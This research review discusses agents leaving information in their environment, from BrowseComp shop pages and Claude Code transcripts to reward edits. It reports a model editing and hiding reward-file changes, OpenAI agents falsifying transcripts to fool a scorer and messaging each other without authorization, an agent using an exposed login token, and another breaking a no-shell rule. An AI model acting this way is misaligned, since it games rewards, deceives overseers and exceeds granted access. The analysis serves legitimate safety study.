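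Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports counts from BrowseComp that cover unintended solutions of every kind, not just those involving shop pages. An improved check flagged 11 questions that a team of Claude agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The team still answered eight correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The same check flagged three more solutions by a single agent, which Anthropic marked as wrong without rerunning the questions.

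So even if shop pages had been behind all 11 flagged solutions, removing them would have lowered the team's score by only three questions. One or two of those losses could be due to chance, since the team got about 13% of all questions wrong. However, a check for leaked answers might miss a page that only steered an agent towards a better search.

### Are the pages like an ant trail?

The forum post argues that this is stigmergy, with the shop pages acting as an ant's scent trail. Agents with the same question are likely to try similar searches, because there are only so many sensible ways to break it up. The pages should therefore cluster around a few phrasings, where later agents are most likely to look. More pages accumulate with every run. The post suggests that finding them may make an agent more confident that it is taking a test.

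One commenter was unsure what an agent could do with knowing that another agent had made the same search. The reply was that the agent could take this into account, but that whether agents could use the pages to converge on the same approach was a question for future work. According to the post, Anthropic's account has too little detail to show whether agents that found the pages settled on the same searches sooner. The participants in the discussion assume that a later agent can recognise the pages as traces of earlier searches. Nobody has shown that the pages improved agents' scores.

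*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), a paper about blockchains, summarises a theory by Francis Heylighen that divides stigmergy into an agent, a medium, a trace, and a rule that links the trace to later actions. Here, the search agents are the agents, the web is the medium, and the shop pages are the traces. For ants, the rule is to follow the scent, but no one has established what search agents do when they find a shop page, or whether they do anything consistent.

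The pages may also be poor guides. An ant's trail can lead to food, but a shop page preserves a query without showing whether it worked. A stuck agent presumably searches more than one that finds the answer quickly, so many of the pages may record failed searches. They could still help an agent that used them to avoid repeating those searches, as the slime mould avoids its own slime.

### Finding the question without the answer

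Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurements in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They ran a search agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of questions and recorded what it came across. The table gives the results for MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. A "suspect site" is one likely to host test material, such as a dataset-sharing site.

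| What the agent came across | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suspect site in its search results | 533 | 90.2% |
| A suspect site only | 934 | 84.4% |
| A suspect site and the question's text, without the answer | 115 | 61.7% |
| A suspect site and the question with its answer | 324 | 97.5% |
| All of these at different points | 183 | 90.2% |

A shop page most resembles the third row because it contains some of the question's wording and normally no answer. The agent did worst on the questions in that row, but the text may not have misled it. Those questions may have been harder, and a harder question leads to a longer search, which gives the agent more chances to come across the question's text. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups of questions are equally difficult, which seems unlikely.

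They also estimated how each discovery changed the agent's chance of reaching a correct answer at any later step. On MedMCQA, finding the answer multiplied this chance by 2.27, while finding only the question's text multiplied it by 0.72. On four of the six sets, finding only the text had no clear effect on this chance. On MedMCQA, finding the text did make the agent about two and a half times as likely to find the answer at each later step, but that depends on the answer being online. A shop page is unlikely to contain anything closer to an answer than a guess that an earlier agent typed in to check.

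### Memory tools that went unused

The search agents left traces without trying to. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes nearly the opposite case, in which agents had a place for notes but hardly used it. Saha also built the memory tool that the study tests.

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 added a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source program, in each of 12 runs. It worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. Three runs had no added memory. In the other nine, the agent had tools to save and retrieve notes, and in some of these the software could also insert relevant notes into the agent's context automatically.

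In the five runs that began with an empty store, the agent never saved more than one note, although its instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. Another run began with four useful notes in the store, but the agent had to retrieve them itself, and it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, the software inserted notes from the same store, and the agent then looked some of them up for more detail. Those runs took 95 and 102 turns, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance, and Saha claims no increase in speed.

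Saha concludes that "voluntary memory does not happen", but one run with useful notes and five without are weak evidence for that. The agent may not have needed notes, since it could get most of what it needed from the code. All 12 runs passed their tests, including the three with no added memory.

When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In nine of the runs, Saha counted 61 times when the agent reread something, and 24 of those times it had first read the material before a compaction. The agent was returning to the source, as the forgetful agent in the T-maze did when it went back to check the cue. Luo and colleagues' coding agents used their memory files much more, but those agents had trained on tasks that depended on the files.

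### The facts in the session files

Saha's second experiment made rereading the source impossible. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to audit 64 files in one long session that kept overflowing its context. At the start, it read ten invented facts, such as a deadline for undoing a software release, in a file that was then deleted. It had to include these facts in its report at the end. Saha ran this once with no memory store and once with software that reinserted the facts after every compaction.

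| | No memory store | Facts reinserted |
|---|---|---|
| Compactions | 108 | 138 |
| Summaries with all ten facts | 2 | 53 |
| Summaries with none of them | 106 | 85 |
| Facts in the final report | 10 | 10 |

The first summary dropped all ten facts in both runs, yet both final reports included them. The agent without a store had recovered them by searching Claude Code's saved session files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session, including file contents and command output, and deletes it after 30 days by default. A copy of the facts therefore remained in the transcript after the original file was deleted.

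The agent ran 260 commands on the computer's command line, and 38 of them searched saved session files for the facts. It had also found the facts once by accident, about a quarter of the way through, while searching for something else. The next two summaries included all ten facts, but the one after that omitted them again.

In Saha's words, the agent "taught itself transcript archaeology", but it may have had a hint. In *Claude Code compaction deep dive v2.1.68*, the GitHub user sam-saffron-jarvis (2026) reconstructed the code of a March 2026 version, in which the message after a compaction can give the location of the full transcript and suggest reading it for missing details. Saha's runs took place in July, and the paper doesn't report whether they included this message. If they did, the agent had been told where to look, and the program's designers had intended it to use the transcript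 as memory.

The agent did break a rule. Its instructions for every phase required it to open files only with the program's reading tool and not to use the shell. The rule limited how the agent could read files but did not forbid reading the transcripts. There was no technical barrier either, since the shell worked.

It is also unclear whether the lack of a memory store caused the search, because the agent with a store searched its transcripts too. That agent had the ten facts but had lost track of which files belonged to which phase of the audit, which the store did not contain. It invented a numbering system that reached "Phase 52" in an audit with 16 phases, then searched its transcripts 37 times for a plan that had never existed. It also covered less of the code than the other agent, finding 70% of the items it was supposed to list compared with 93%, though it had a tighter limit on how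 much it could read at once. In both runs, the agent searched old session files when it lacked something the task required.

The summaries passed the invented numbering from one compaction to the next. In a pilot run, one summary included the claim that the agent had kept all ten facts, but none of the facts. A summary can record something false, just as Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent could set the bit without pressing the button. A transcript's record of what a file contained is more reliable because the software copies it automatically. But the transcript also preserves the agent's own mistakes, so an agent that searches it may take an earlier error for a fact.

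### Reading without having written

The agent in the T-maze had to learn to set the lamp and to read it at the same time. When a system keeps records automatically, the agent only has to learn to read them. Claude Code had saved the ten facts before the agent needed them, so the agent only had to find them. With a memory tool that stores only what the agent chooses to save, the agent has to learn both saving and reading.

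In the shared-store experiments by Abrahamsson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 also read much more readily than it wrote, and the difference was larger for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. In 100 groups of the original experiment, Gemini never saved a result that its partner needed. When the value was already in the store, both agents gave the right answer in all 50 groups, in both versions of the experiment. Across all the models in the main study, there were 501 groups in which a list of entries included one written by another agent, and in 493 of them an agent then read another agent's entry.

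The agents rarely seemed to think that someone else had written these entries. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of 381 paired agents that had read another agent's entry, and only 21 mentioned another worker, process or person. None of the 100 running on GPT-6 Astra did. Most had looked up a value that their task named. An agent can therefore depend on what another agent left without either of them treating it as a message. This makes it more plausible that search agents would use what they find on shop pages. However, the store contained exactly the number each agent was missing, while a shop page usually contains only another agent's attempt to find the answer.

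## Edits to reward files and logs

Training programs automatically keep records, such as a file of an agent's rewards and a log of its actions. If an agent can influence one of these records and see it later, it could use the record as memory. No published experiment appears to show a trained agent storing task information in a reward file or log and using it later, so the evidence that agents might do this is indirect.

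Coding agents do use ordinary files as memory. In an example from Luo and colleagues' November experiments, an agent had to furnish a living room over six shopping sessions. In the first session, it noted that the upholstery was velvet. After the environment erased its conversation, the agent used its notes to work out what the next item had to be. The folder that held those notes was provided for that purpose. In their September experiments, the environment asked the agent to write a notes file but never wrote in the file or cleared it, so everything the agent found there was its own. A reward file is different because the training program also writes to it, and an agent that adds something changes a record that other people rely on.

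### A corridor where the last reward is the memory

An agent can store information in its reward without editing anything. Suppose the T-maze has a corridor 20 steps long, and the sign at the entrance points left or right with equal probability. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct turn at the junction and 0 for a wrong one. It has two actions for stepping forward, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of -0.01. It observes its position and last reward but has no internal memory. The policy below always makes the correct turn.

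| Current observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Sign for left | Costly step |
| Sign for right | Free step |
| Corridor, last reward −0.01 | Costly step |
| Corridor, last reward 0 | Free step |
| Junction, last reward −0.01 | Turn left |
| Junction, last reward 0 | Turn right |

The last reward holds one bit for one step, so the agent has to write it again each time it moves. When the sign points left, this takes 20 costly steps. The average return is

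½(1 − 20 × 0.01) + ½(1) = 0.9

An agent that cannot see its last reward averages 0.5. Wu and colleagues found that communicating through actions often makes an agent worse at its task. Here, the agent loses an average of 0.1 by sending a message to itself. This loss grows with the length of the corridor. At 100 steps, the agent would do just as well by taking steps that carry no penalty and guessing.

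The agent has not tampered with anything. It really paid for each costly step, and the record of what it paid is accurate.

A simple learner would have trouble finding this policy. Let *a* − *b* measure how much the agent's first step depends on the sign, and *c* − *d* how much its turn depends on the last reward, as with the lamp. Let *m* be the difference between its chance of taking a costly step after a costly one and after a free one. Its chance of a correct turn is

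½ + ½(*a* − *b*)*m*¹⁹(*c* − *d*)

because it has to copy the bit 19 times between the first step and the turn. Suppose it reads the sign and turns at the junction perfectly, but copies the previous step correctly only 95% of the time. Then *m* is 0.9, and it makes the correct turn in about 57% of episodes. It still spends 0.1 on costly steps on average, which leaves a return of 0.47, less than it would get by guessing. Copying pays only once it is about 96% reliable, so training would normally discourage the habit long before then. A one-step corridor requires no copying at all, so an agent might learn the policy if its designer started there and gradually lengthened the corridor.

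An agent built on a language model might simply work out the policy, as OpenAI's agents worked out that directory names could carry messages. But if the agent can keep notes in a file, writing there is much easier.

### Agents that watch the score

Some trained agents respond to a display of their score. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The displayed score was often as prominent on these maps as the agent's character.

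One explanation they considered was that the agent used the score to track where it was on its route. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that follows the same route each time will reach the same point with the same score, and it could learn which way to go at each score. The agent would then be using the score as a record of its earlier moves to choose the next one.

To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score while the trained agent played. They froze it, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it with a random number at similar intervals. They recorded the first 1,000 steps of 50 games. The agent earned less than usual, typically because it died early. The size of the drop varied, and Atrey and colleagues single out the reset and random-number versions.

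The agent was therefore sensitive to the score, but that doesn't mean it used the score as memory. An agent can't track its progress from a frozen score, so if it had relied on the score to keep its place, freezing it should also have badly hurt its play. The jumping scores may have hurt its play more because they produced combinations of score and board that the network had never seen. Even if the agent did read its place from the score, it didn't need to write anything there on purpose, because the score already changed as it earned points for reward.

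In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Sonic the Hedgehog with only the scoreboard visible. The agent still reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they normally stopped training. But the scoreboard includes a timer that runs whatever the agent does, so an agent that has learned when to jump can use it as a clock without storing anything. The scoreboard also did not record the reward, which the agent earned by moving forward through the level.

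Song and colleagues regard the scoreboard as a distraction that keeps agents from learning skills they can use elsewhere. An agent that uses a clock or score to tell where it is in a level will lose track when the level changes. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, average rewards on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one kind of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

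### What counts as tampering

In the corridor example, the reward record was accurate. To judge cases where an agent changes the record itself, we need a more exact definition of tampering. Everitt and colleagues base theirs on the designer's assumptions, for example that the agent will leave the program that computes its reward alone. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function in a way that violates one of these assumptions.

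Their example is a grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. At each step its reward is

*R* = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds, so θ_d should be 1 and θ_r should be −1. These values start out reversed, and a user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also switch each value by standing on a particular square. The designer assumes the agent will neither use these squares nor avoid the user. An agent that maximizes its reward will set both values to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Avoiding the user would also be tampering, even though the agent would not change either value itself.

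An agent can also leave the reward function alone and change the information that reaches it. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. They define it as changing how the function's input relates to the facts that matter for the task, in ways the designer did not intend. For example, a robot is allowed to turn its head, which changes what its camera sees, but not to tape a picture of a diamond to the lens. If a program scores an agent by reading a log, the log is part of the reward function's input.

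These definitions do not depend on the agent's motive. An agent that edits a reward file only to remind itself of something may still be tampering with it. Suppose the T-maze keeps its rewards in a file that the agent can read and edit, and the training program adds up the entries at the end of the episode. The agent now takes only unpenalized steps and uses the file to record that the sign pointed left. The table compares three ways of using the file with the original method of taking penalized steps.

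| How the agent records "left" | Average reward earned | Average reward in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 20 costly steps | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Adds a false entry of −0.01 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Adds a false entry of +0.01 | 1 | 1.005 |
| Adds a comment that the program ignores | 1 | 1 |

All four methods store the same bit. Both false entries are tampering if the designer assumed that only the training program would add rewards, even though one of them lowers the agent's recorded reward. The comment is harder to classify because it is tampering if the designer assumed that the agent would not write in the file, but not if the designer assumed only that the entries would be correct. Many designers have probably never decided which of these they assume.

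Everitt and colleagues mention two ways in which a reward function could carry information. If others can see the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. An agent might also change it to learn something useful from the user's reaction. They don't consider memory as a reason for changing a reward function. In this part of their analysis, the agent can see the full state of its environment, so it doesn't need to record what it saw earlier.

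They also point out that an agent has less to gain by corrupting information it needs. By that reasoning, an agent that used a log as memory would have reason to keep it informative. This would not necessarily help anyone else, since an entry of +0.01 can mean "left" to the agent and still be false as the reward that the training program reads.

### Reward stored in the positions of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which the reward is represented by the distance along one axis between two blocks that an agent can pick up. At each step, a program writes the reward by placing the second block at the right distance from the first block's original position. The agent then receives the reward given by the current distance between the blocks. If the agent moves the second block, the error lasts only until the next write, but if it moves the first,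 every later reading is wrong by the same amount.

A simple measure of tampering is therefore the difference between the number the program writes and the number the agent then reads. For the penalized steps in the T-maze, the difference is zero, because both numbers are −0.01. If the agent shifted the first block to remind itself to turn left, the difference would be nonzero, and the reminder would last for the rest of the episode. A shift in one direction would also raise every later reward, so the agent could gain both a memory and extra reward from a single push.

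The measurement does not show why the agent moved the block. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order. An agent can bump into the blocks while exploring, and it can disturb them without doing worse at its task. The researchers expect accidental tampering to be more common when the agent has to handle the same things that carry its feedback. Similarly, a coding agent may open, move or delete files in its working folder as part of its job, so it could accidentally change a log kept there.

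Kumar and colleagues also describe how three kinds of agent behaved in a room with apples to collect. An agent that learned from the reward reading went straight to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. The third agent received advice about how good each action was and tried to take the highest-rated action at each step. It collected apples as intended until it came close enough to a block to change the reading immediately, and then it picked the block up.

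These agents tampered when moving the blocks improved the feedback they were trying to maximize. REALab could also test whether an agent would use the blocks as memory, because agents can move the blocks and later see them where they left them. Nobody seems to have tried this with a task that requires memory.

### The reward edits of 2024

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment in which a language model edited a file that appeared to compute its reward. Researchers first trained the model in environments that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of cheating. The model began by echoing users' political views and later learned to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to what they presented as its own training code, though they had never trained it to change its reward.

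The model edited its reward file in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of these it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful made no such edits in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter users made the edits much rarer but did not stop them. Anthropic stressed that the setting was artificial, because the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden place to reason.

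The figure of 45 led to a dispute because it counts every trial in which the model changed the reward function, whatever its reason. The model's task was to find out how many training episodes it had completed. The folder didn't contain that number, only a program that always returned a reward of −10 and a test that checked whether anyone had changed it. A critic who read about 32 of the samples objected that many of the edits were harmless or confused. The model sometimes told the user what it had done and gave an innocent reason.

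Another reader, who thought the critic had quoted unusually innocent examples, independently rated seven samples. The reader judged two clearly malign, one partly malign, three partly benign, and one too confused to classify. In one of the clearly malign samples, the model deleted the test because it was in the way and gave itself a reward of a million.

In one of the partly benign samples, the model was trying to find the episode count and changed the reward to 999, apparently because it expected a different number to reveal the count. When it ran the test, the error message contained 999, and the model reported that it had completed 999 episodes. Of these samples, this one comes closest to using a reward file as memory, because the model wrote a number there, read it back and relied on it. But the model had made up the number, so it contained no information about the task.

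One of the study's authors replied that the edits were objectionable even when the model meant well, because the user had asked only for a count and the model had changed the reward function without being asked. The author agreed that the paper should have explained that some of the reasoning looked benign, and said that the next draft would.

The author and the critic were partly answering different questions. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, a good motive does not excuse an edit that breaks the designer's conditions, which supports the author. But the critic was right that 45 is not a count of attempts to gain reward. The critic also argued that the file could not have been the model's real reward function, because the researchers had told the model that its rewards came from a separate preference model, and the program returned −10 for everything. The author accepted that the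 scenario was unrealistic. The experiment shows that the model would edit a file labelled as its reward function, but is weaker evidence about what the model would do with the real one.

### Transcripts altered to mislead a scorer

Some of the edits that OpenAI's agents made to records in 2026 were attempts to do what the task asked. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a test website and make the post's "updated" time read noon on a particular day. The website had no setting for this. The agent explored its environment, found that it had far more access than anyone had intended, and changed the time to the false one the task required. It received a reward for this.

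During the July evaluations, agents had a different reason to alter the transcripts of their own actions. Their instructions told them to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had found another way to work out the flags. They expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained flag, so they looked for ways to make the transcripts misleading.

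Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their set of about 1,300 transcripts showed a clear interest in editing reward files or logs. More than 15% of the assignments given out by PHASEONE10841's successor were directly about such edits. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the recorded action or result differs from what really happened. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. These agents were picked mainly because they had used the board, so the rate among all the agents OpenAI launched was probably much lower.

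The motive is much clearer than in the 2024 samples. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's reasoning about altering its transcript was about the automated scorer, not a human reader. OpenAI also found that the agents reasoned very openly about trying to deceive graders, and it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents seemed uninterested in altering the reasoning itself, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

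The agents wanted another reader to find false information in the transcripts, and were not using them as memory. Some also wanted to erase evidence that they had seen a flag too early. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent succeeded in altering its transcript after the fact, but could not rule it out. Many transcripts have small gaps, but a gap alone does not show tampering, because container resets removed parts of the record.

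The agents were trying to fool a scorer that read transcripts, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer did not read them. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues contain falsified actions. Graders and monitors may use a different set of logs. Or OpenAI may mean that the agents never changed a log after the system wrote it, in which case an unaltered log could still mislead by accurately recording a false result. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation, so neither account resolves the discrepancy.

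## The conditions under which agents store information in the environment

Agents have stored information in bits, files, their own position, card-game hints and a package repository, but nobody has shown a trained agent storing it in a reward file. The table compares the main cases, including some in which the agent only read information it had not written.

| Case | Who can write | How long the trace lasts | Who reads it | What the agent lacks | What it gains | Origin |
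|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with one bit | The cart | Until the cart changes it | The cart | Sight of its load | Reward for delivery | Trained |
| Coding agents' notes | The agent | One episode | The agent, after losing its conversation | Its earlier work | Task reward | Trained |
| Path drawn on a grid | The designer | The whole run | The agent | Capacity to learn the grid | More visits to the goal | Trained |
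| Fading trail on a grid | The agent, by moving | About 144 steps | The agent | Capacity to learn the grid | Perhaps a few more visits | Trained |
| Robot's position in a maze | The robot, by moving | Until it leaves its route | The robot | Sight of earlier signs | The right destination | Evolved |
| Hints in Hanabi | The player giving the hint | A few turns | Teammates | Sight of their own cards | Shared points | Trained |
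| Package repository | Any agent with access | Until OpenAI removes it | Other agents, or the writer after a reset | A file or a solvable task | Sometimes help, sometimes nothing | Improvised |
| Shop pages | Any agent that searches | Long after the run | Possibly later agents | An answer | No known benefit | By-product |
| Saved session files | The software | 30 days by default | The agent | Facts lost from its context | A complete report | Improvised reading |

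In most of the trained and evolved cases, the trace is gone by the end of the episode and the agent that leaves it shares in the reward. Messages in the package repository and shop pages outlast the episode, and their benefits can go entirely to other agents. But these two cases also involve language models, real computer systems and much longer tasks, so the table cannot show which of these differences matters. Finding out would require experiments that change one condition at a time.

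### When a note is worth its cost

Suppose the T-maze pays 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a wrong one. At the entrance, the agent can pay *c* to record what the sign shows. It reaches the junction *n* steps later and misreads its record with probability *e*. The expected value of writing is then

−*c* + γⁿ(1 − *e*)

An agent that relies on internal memory, and turns correctly with probability *m*, can expect γⁿ*m*. Writing is therefore worthwhile if

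*c* < γⁿ[(1 − *e*) − *m*]

With γ = 0.99, *n* = 20 and *e* = 0.1, an agent that would otherwise guess (*m* = 0.5) should give up at most about 0.33 in reward to store a record. If its internal memory is right 90% of the time, it should give up nothing, because the record is no more reliable than its memory.

A longer corridor weakens the incentive to write by reducing the present value of the reward, so at 100 steps the limit for the guessing agent is only 0.15. But it may also strengthen the incentive by making internal memory less reliable. An agent whose internal accuracy falls from 0.9 at 20 steps to 0.5 at 100 has some reason to write in the long corridor but none in the short one.

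The limit can be higher than the inequality gives. An agent with a lamp needs to press the switch only when the sign points north, which halves the average reward it gives up and raises the limit at 20 steps from 0.33 to 0.65. The limit is also higher if the agent can tell when its memory has failed. Suppose it remembers perfectly in four-fifths of episodes and knows that it remembers nothing in the rest. Its internal accuracy is 0.9, so the inequality gives a limit of zero. But if it uses the record only when its memory fails, it turns correctly 98% of the time, and the record is worth giving up as much as about 0.07 of reward per episode. OpenAI's agents similarly backed up notes on the message board in case their containers reset.

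A separate write action also delays the reward by a step, which would reduce the T-maze agent's discounted return by only about 0.007. Peshkin and colleagues point out that a designer can usually avoid even this loss by not discounting the steps an agent uses for its memory.

The inequality applies to an agent that already knows how to use its record. For a beginner that is only 10 percentage points more likely to turn north when the lamp is lit, pressing is worthwhile only if the penalty per press is at most 0.08. At any penalty between 0.08 and 0.65, training therefore discourages the agent from learning a policy that would be worth having.

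### Access and persistence

Storing information in the environment requires access and persistence by definition, but experiments can show whether agents depend on a particular channel. Luo and colleagues tested this by blanking coding agents' notes, and Abrahamsson and colleagues by replacing a shared store with private ones.

How long a record has to last is less clear. Martin and colleagues used only one fading rate for the agent's own trail. Nobody seems to have varied the lifetime of records during training and measured how much agents wrote.

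### Need

The inequality predicts that a record is most valuable to an agent that would do badly without it. The results of Martin and colleagues fit this prediction when the designer draws the path. Drawing the shortest path multiplied visits to the goal by 35 for the smallest linear agents, but by only 1.2 for the largest. The smallest agents also had the narrowest view, so memory may not fully explain the difference.

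This pattern does not appear when the agent makes its own trail. From the smallest agents to the largest, the trail increased the number of visits by 36%, 6%, 11%, 19% and 4%. These agents could not choose whether to leave a trail, so the experiment also cannot show whether a greater need makes an agent write more. Martin and colleagues leave to future work whether agents can deliberately create traces that they later benefit from.

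Peshkin and colleagues' experiments also don't show whether an agent would ignore an extra bit it did not need, because the agent had no such bit in the one problem that required no memory. Eichhorn and colleagues did vary need, by changing how many tests their language-model agents could run, but two of the models wrote most when need was intermediate.

The evidence on whether blocked tasks lead agents to store information in the environment is only observational, and agents that could not solve their tasks also had more time to find the message board. OpenAI attributes the July incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Because all three were present, it is unclear whether any one of them alone would have been enough to cause the incident.

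An agent does not always leave a note when its task is blocked. In May, the day after one agent posted its request for a protein file, another agent that needed the same file searched the web for its name, contents and related source code, then used someone's exposed login token to look for it on Hugging Face. Need may therefore lead an agent to try many solutions, of which leaving a note is only one.

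### Learnability

The best-tested condition is whether the agent can learn to use the channel. Toro Icarte and colleagues changed only the form of the memory, keeping the task and the learning algorithm the same. In the room with the button, agents failed to use a one-bit memory consistently but did better when they could save one past observation.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent's own behaviour determines what its record means. A learner estimates the value of an action *a* after an observation *o* as an average over the situations *s* that look like *o*:

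*q*(*o*, *a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *o*) *q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *P*(*s* | *o*) is the probability that the agent is in situation *s* when it observes *o*. This probability depends on the agent's current policy. Suppose *o* is a lit lamp at the junction. If the agent has been pressing the switch mainly when the sign points north, most of the probability is on mazes where north is correct. If the agent then starts pressing the switch for south instead, a lit lamp indicates that south is correct, and the old estimates are wrong.

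Small changes in policy are safer because they change the meaning of the record only slightly. With accurate estimates, an algorithm that takes small steps will settle on a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may be better. Toro Icarte and colleagues found an example in a variation of their memory game. One slot was enough memory for the best policy, but the learner settled on a worse one. It found the best policy when it had a larger memory.

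The reward also has to provide enough information about which writes were useful. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, an earlier team trained agents with continuous-valued memories by imitation because reward alone was not enough. The VAPS algorithm has a related limitation: its corrections shrink towards zero as a trial gets longer. Peshkin and colleagues consider this sensible because the final reward provides less information about any one action when there have been many, but it also means that an agent learns little from a write made long before the reward.

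Language models learn to use a channel much more easily, but the form of the memory still made a difference for Luo and colleagues' coding agents, which adopted ordinary files but not special-purpose tools.

### Habits from other training

The evidence that training on other tasks makes agents leave notes is weaker, because OpenAI based its explanation on looking back at training runs. A test would compare two otherwise identical models, only one of which had trained with the official collaboration tool.

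Comparisons between existing models suggest that training affects how often agents store information in the environment. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' shared-store experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 under the same instructions. But the two models come from different companies and differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show which part of their training was responsible.

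### Notes that help only other episodes

Reinforcement learning usually strengthens an action according to the reward that follows in the same episode. An agent can therefore learn to record a road sign for itself, because it earns the reward a few steps later. It is puzzling that training would also produce agents that leave notes for someone else, since they may earn nothing for doing so.

Suppose writing a note lowers the writer's expected reward by *c* and raises the reader's by *g*. Together, the two agents gain *g* − *c*. But the usual training update attributes the loss *c* to writing the note and the gain *g* to whatever the reader did, including reading it. Over time, this should produce agents that read notes but don't write them. Some models in the shared-store experiment behaved this way, although there could be other reasons.

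The agents on OpenAI's July board were being evaluated, so they could not have learned to write on it from rewards earned there. The tendency must have come from earlier training, where it could have developed in several ways.

One condition is that an agent that posts a message sometimes gets a reply before its own episode ends. The reply can help it earn more in that episode, and ordinary training will then reinforce posting. OpenAI illustrates the messages it found in training with an invented example, in which an agent gives its answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. The July agents also had exchanges like this. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that offered to help keep a modified program in Artifactory's cache if another agent would do the same for it, and the other agent agreed.

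Replies cannot explain everything the agents did, however. Agents sought information about how the scorer worked, but it ran only after they had submitted their answers and stopped. One agent reasoned that it could leave a script that would detect a program reading the flag file and report this to the message board. The script could help only other agents, and if it malfunctioned, it could interrupt the scoring and make the agent that left it fail its task. One agent considering this noted that it would never see the result and that leaving the script "would be altruistic". Wijk and colleagues counted 351 messages connected with such scripts.

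The agents may have thought that some of this generosity required little sacrifice. Those that recruited others for risky experiments often looked for agents with little of their budget left. One recruiter told another agent that it had no score to lose because it had already seen its flag by improper means. This was probably untrue, because the scorer did not read transcripts, but an agent that believed it would have thought *c* was close to zero.

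### Copies of the same model

Many agents in a training run may be copies of one network, so an update from one episode changes them all. The usual update still doesn't credit the writer with the reader's reward, even though a network whose copies help one another will earn more overall whenever *g* is greater than *c*. To give the writer that credit, the training method would have to add up rewards across episodes.

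Some methods would even penalize the writer for helping. They score each attempt relative to the average of several attempts at the same task. Suppose two agents would both fail on their own, but one writes a note that lets the other succeed. Their rewards are 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5 and the writer scores −0.5. Without the note, both would have scored 0.

Agents that are copies of each other could still find it easier to communicate. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to contain too little context. They suggest this may be because the writers and readers were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. In the inequality, shared weights could reduce *e* and so make writing more worthwhile, but they do not by themselves give the writer any of the reader's reward.

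Collaboration training is a more direct explanation. An agent using OpenAI's official tool works on the same task as its helpers, so a useful message can increase the agent's reward. If the agent learns a general habit of helping, it may keep helping when the reward goes to someone else. If writing notes takes little effort, training would then only weakly discourage the habit. This would fit the roughly constant overall rate of unauthorized communication in OpenAI's training run, but not the rise in more serious forms of it.

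### How training can reward a benefit it should ignore

Some other part of the training process may also reward helpfulness that the update within each episode ignores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in a simple game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. On a shared message board, the incentive to help later episodes can be present, but training that scores each episode separately should keep it hidden.

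Their game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives its reward.

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. But Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent was supposed to maximize only its current reward and defect every time.

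Agents trained with an ordinary algorithm almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners still ignored future rewards when they updated their policies, but they often cooperated when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

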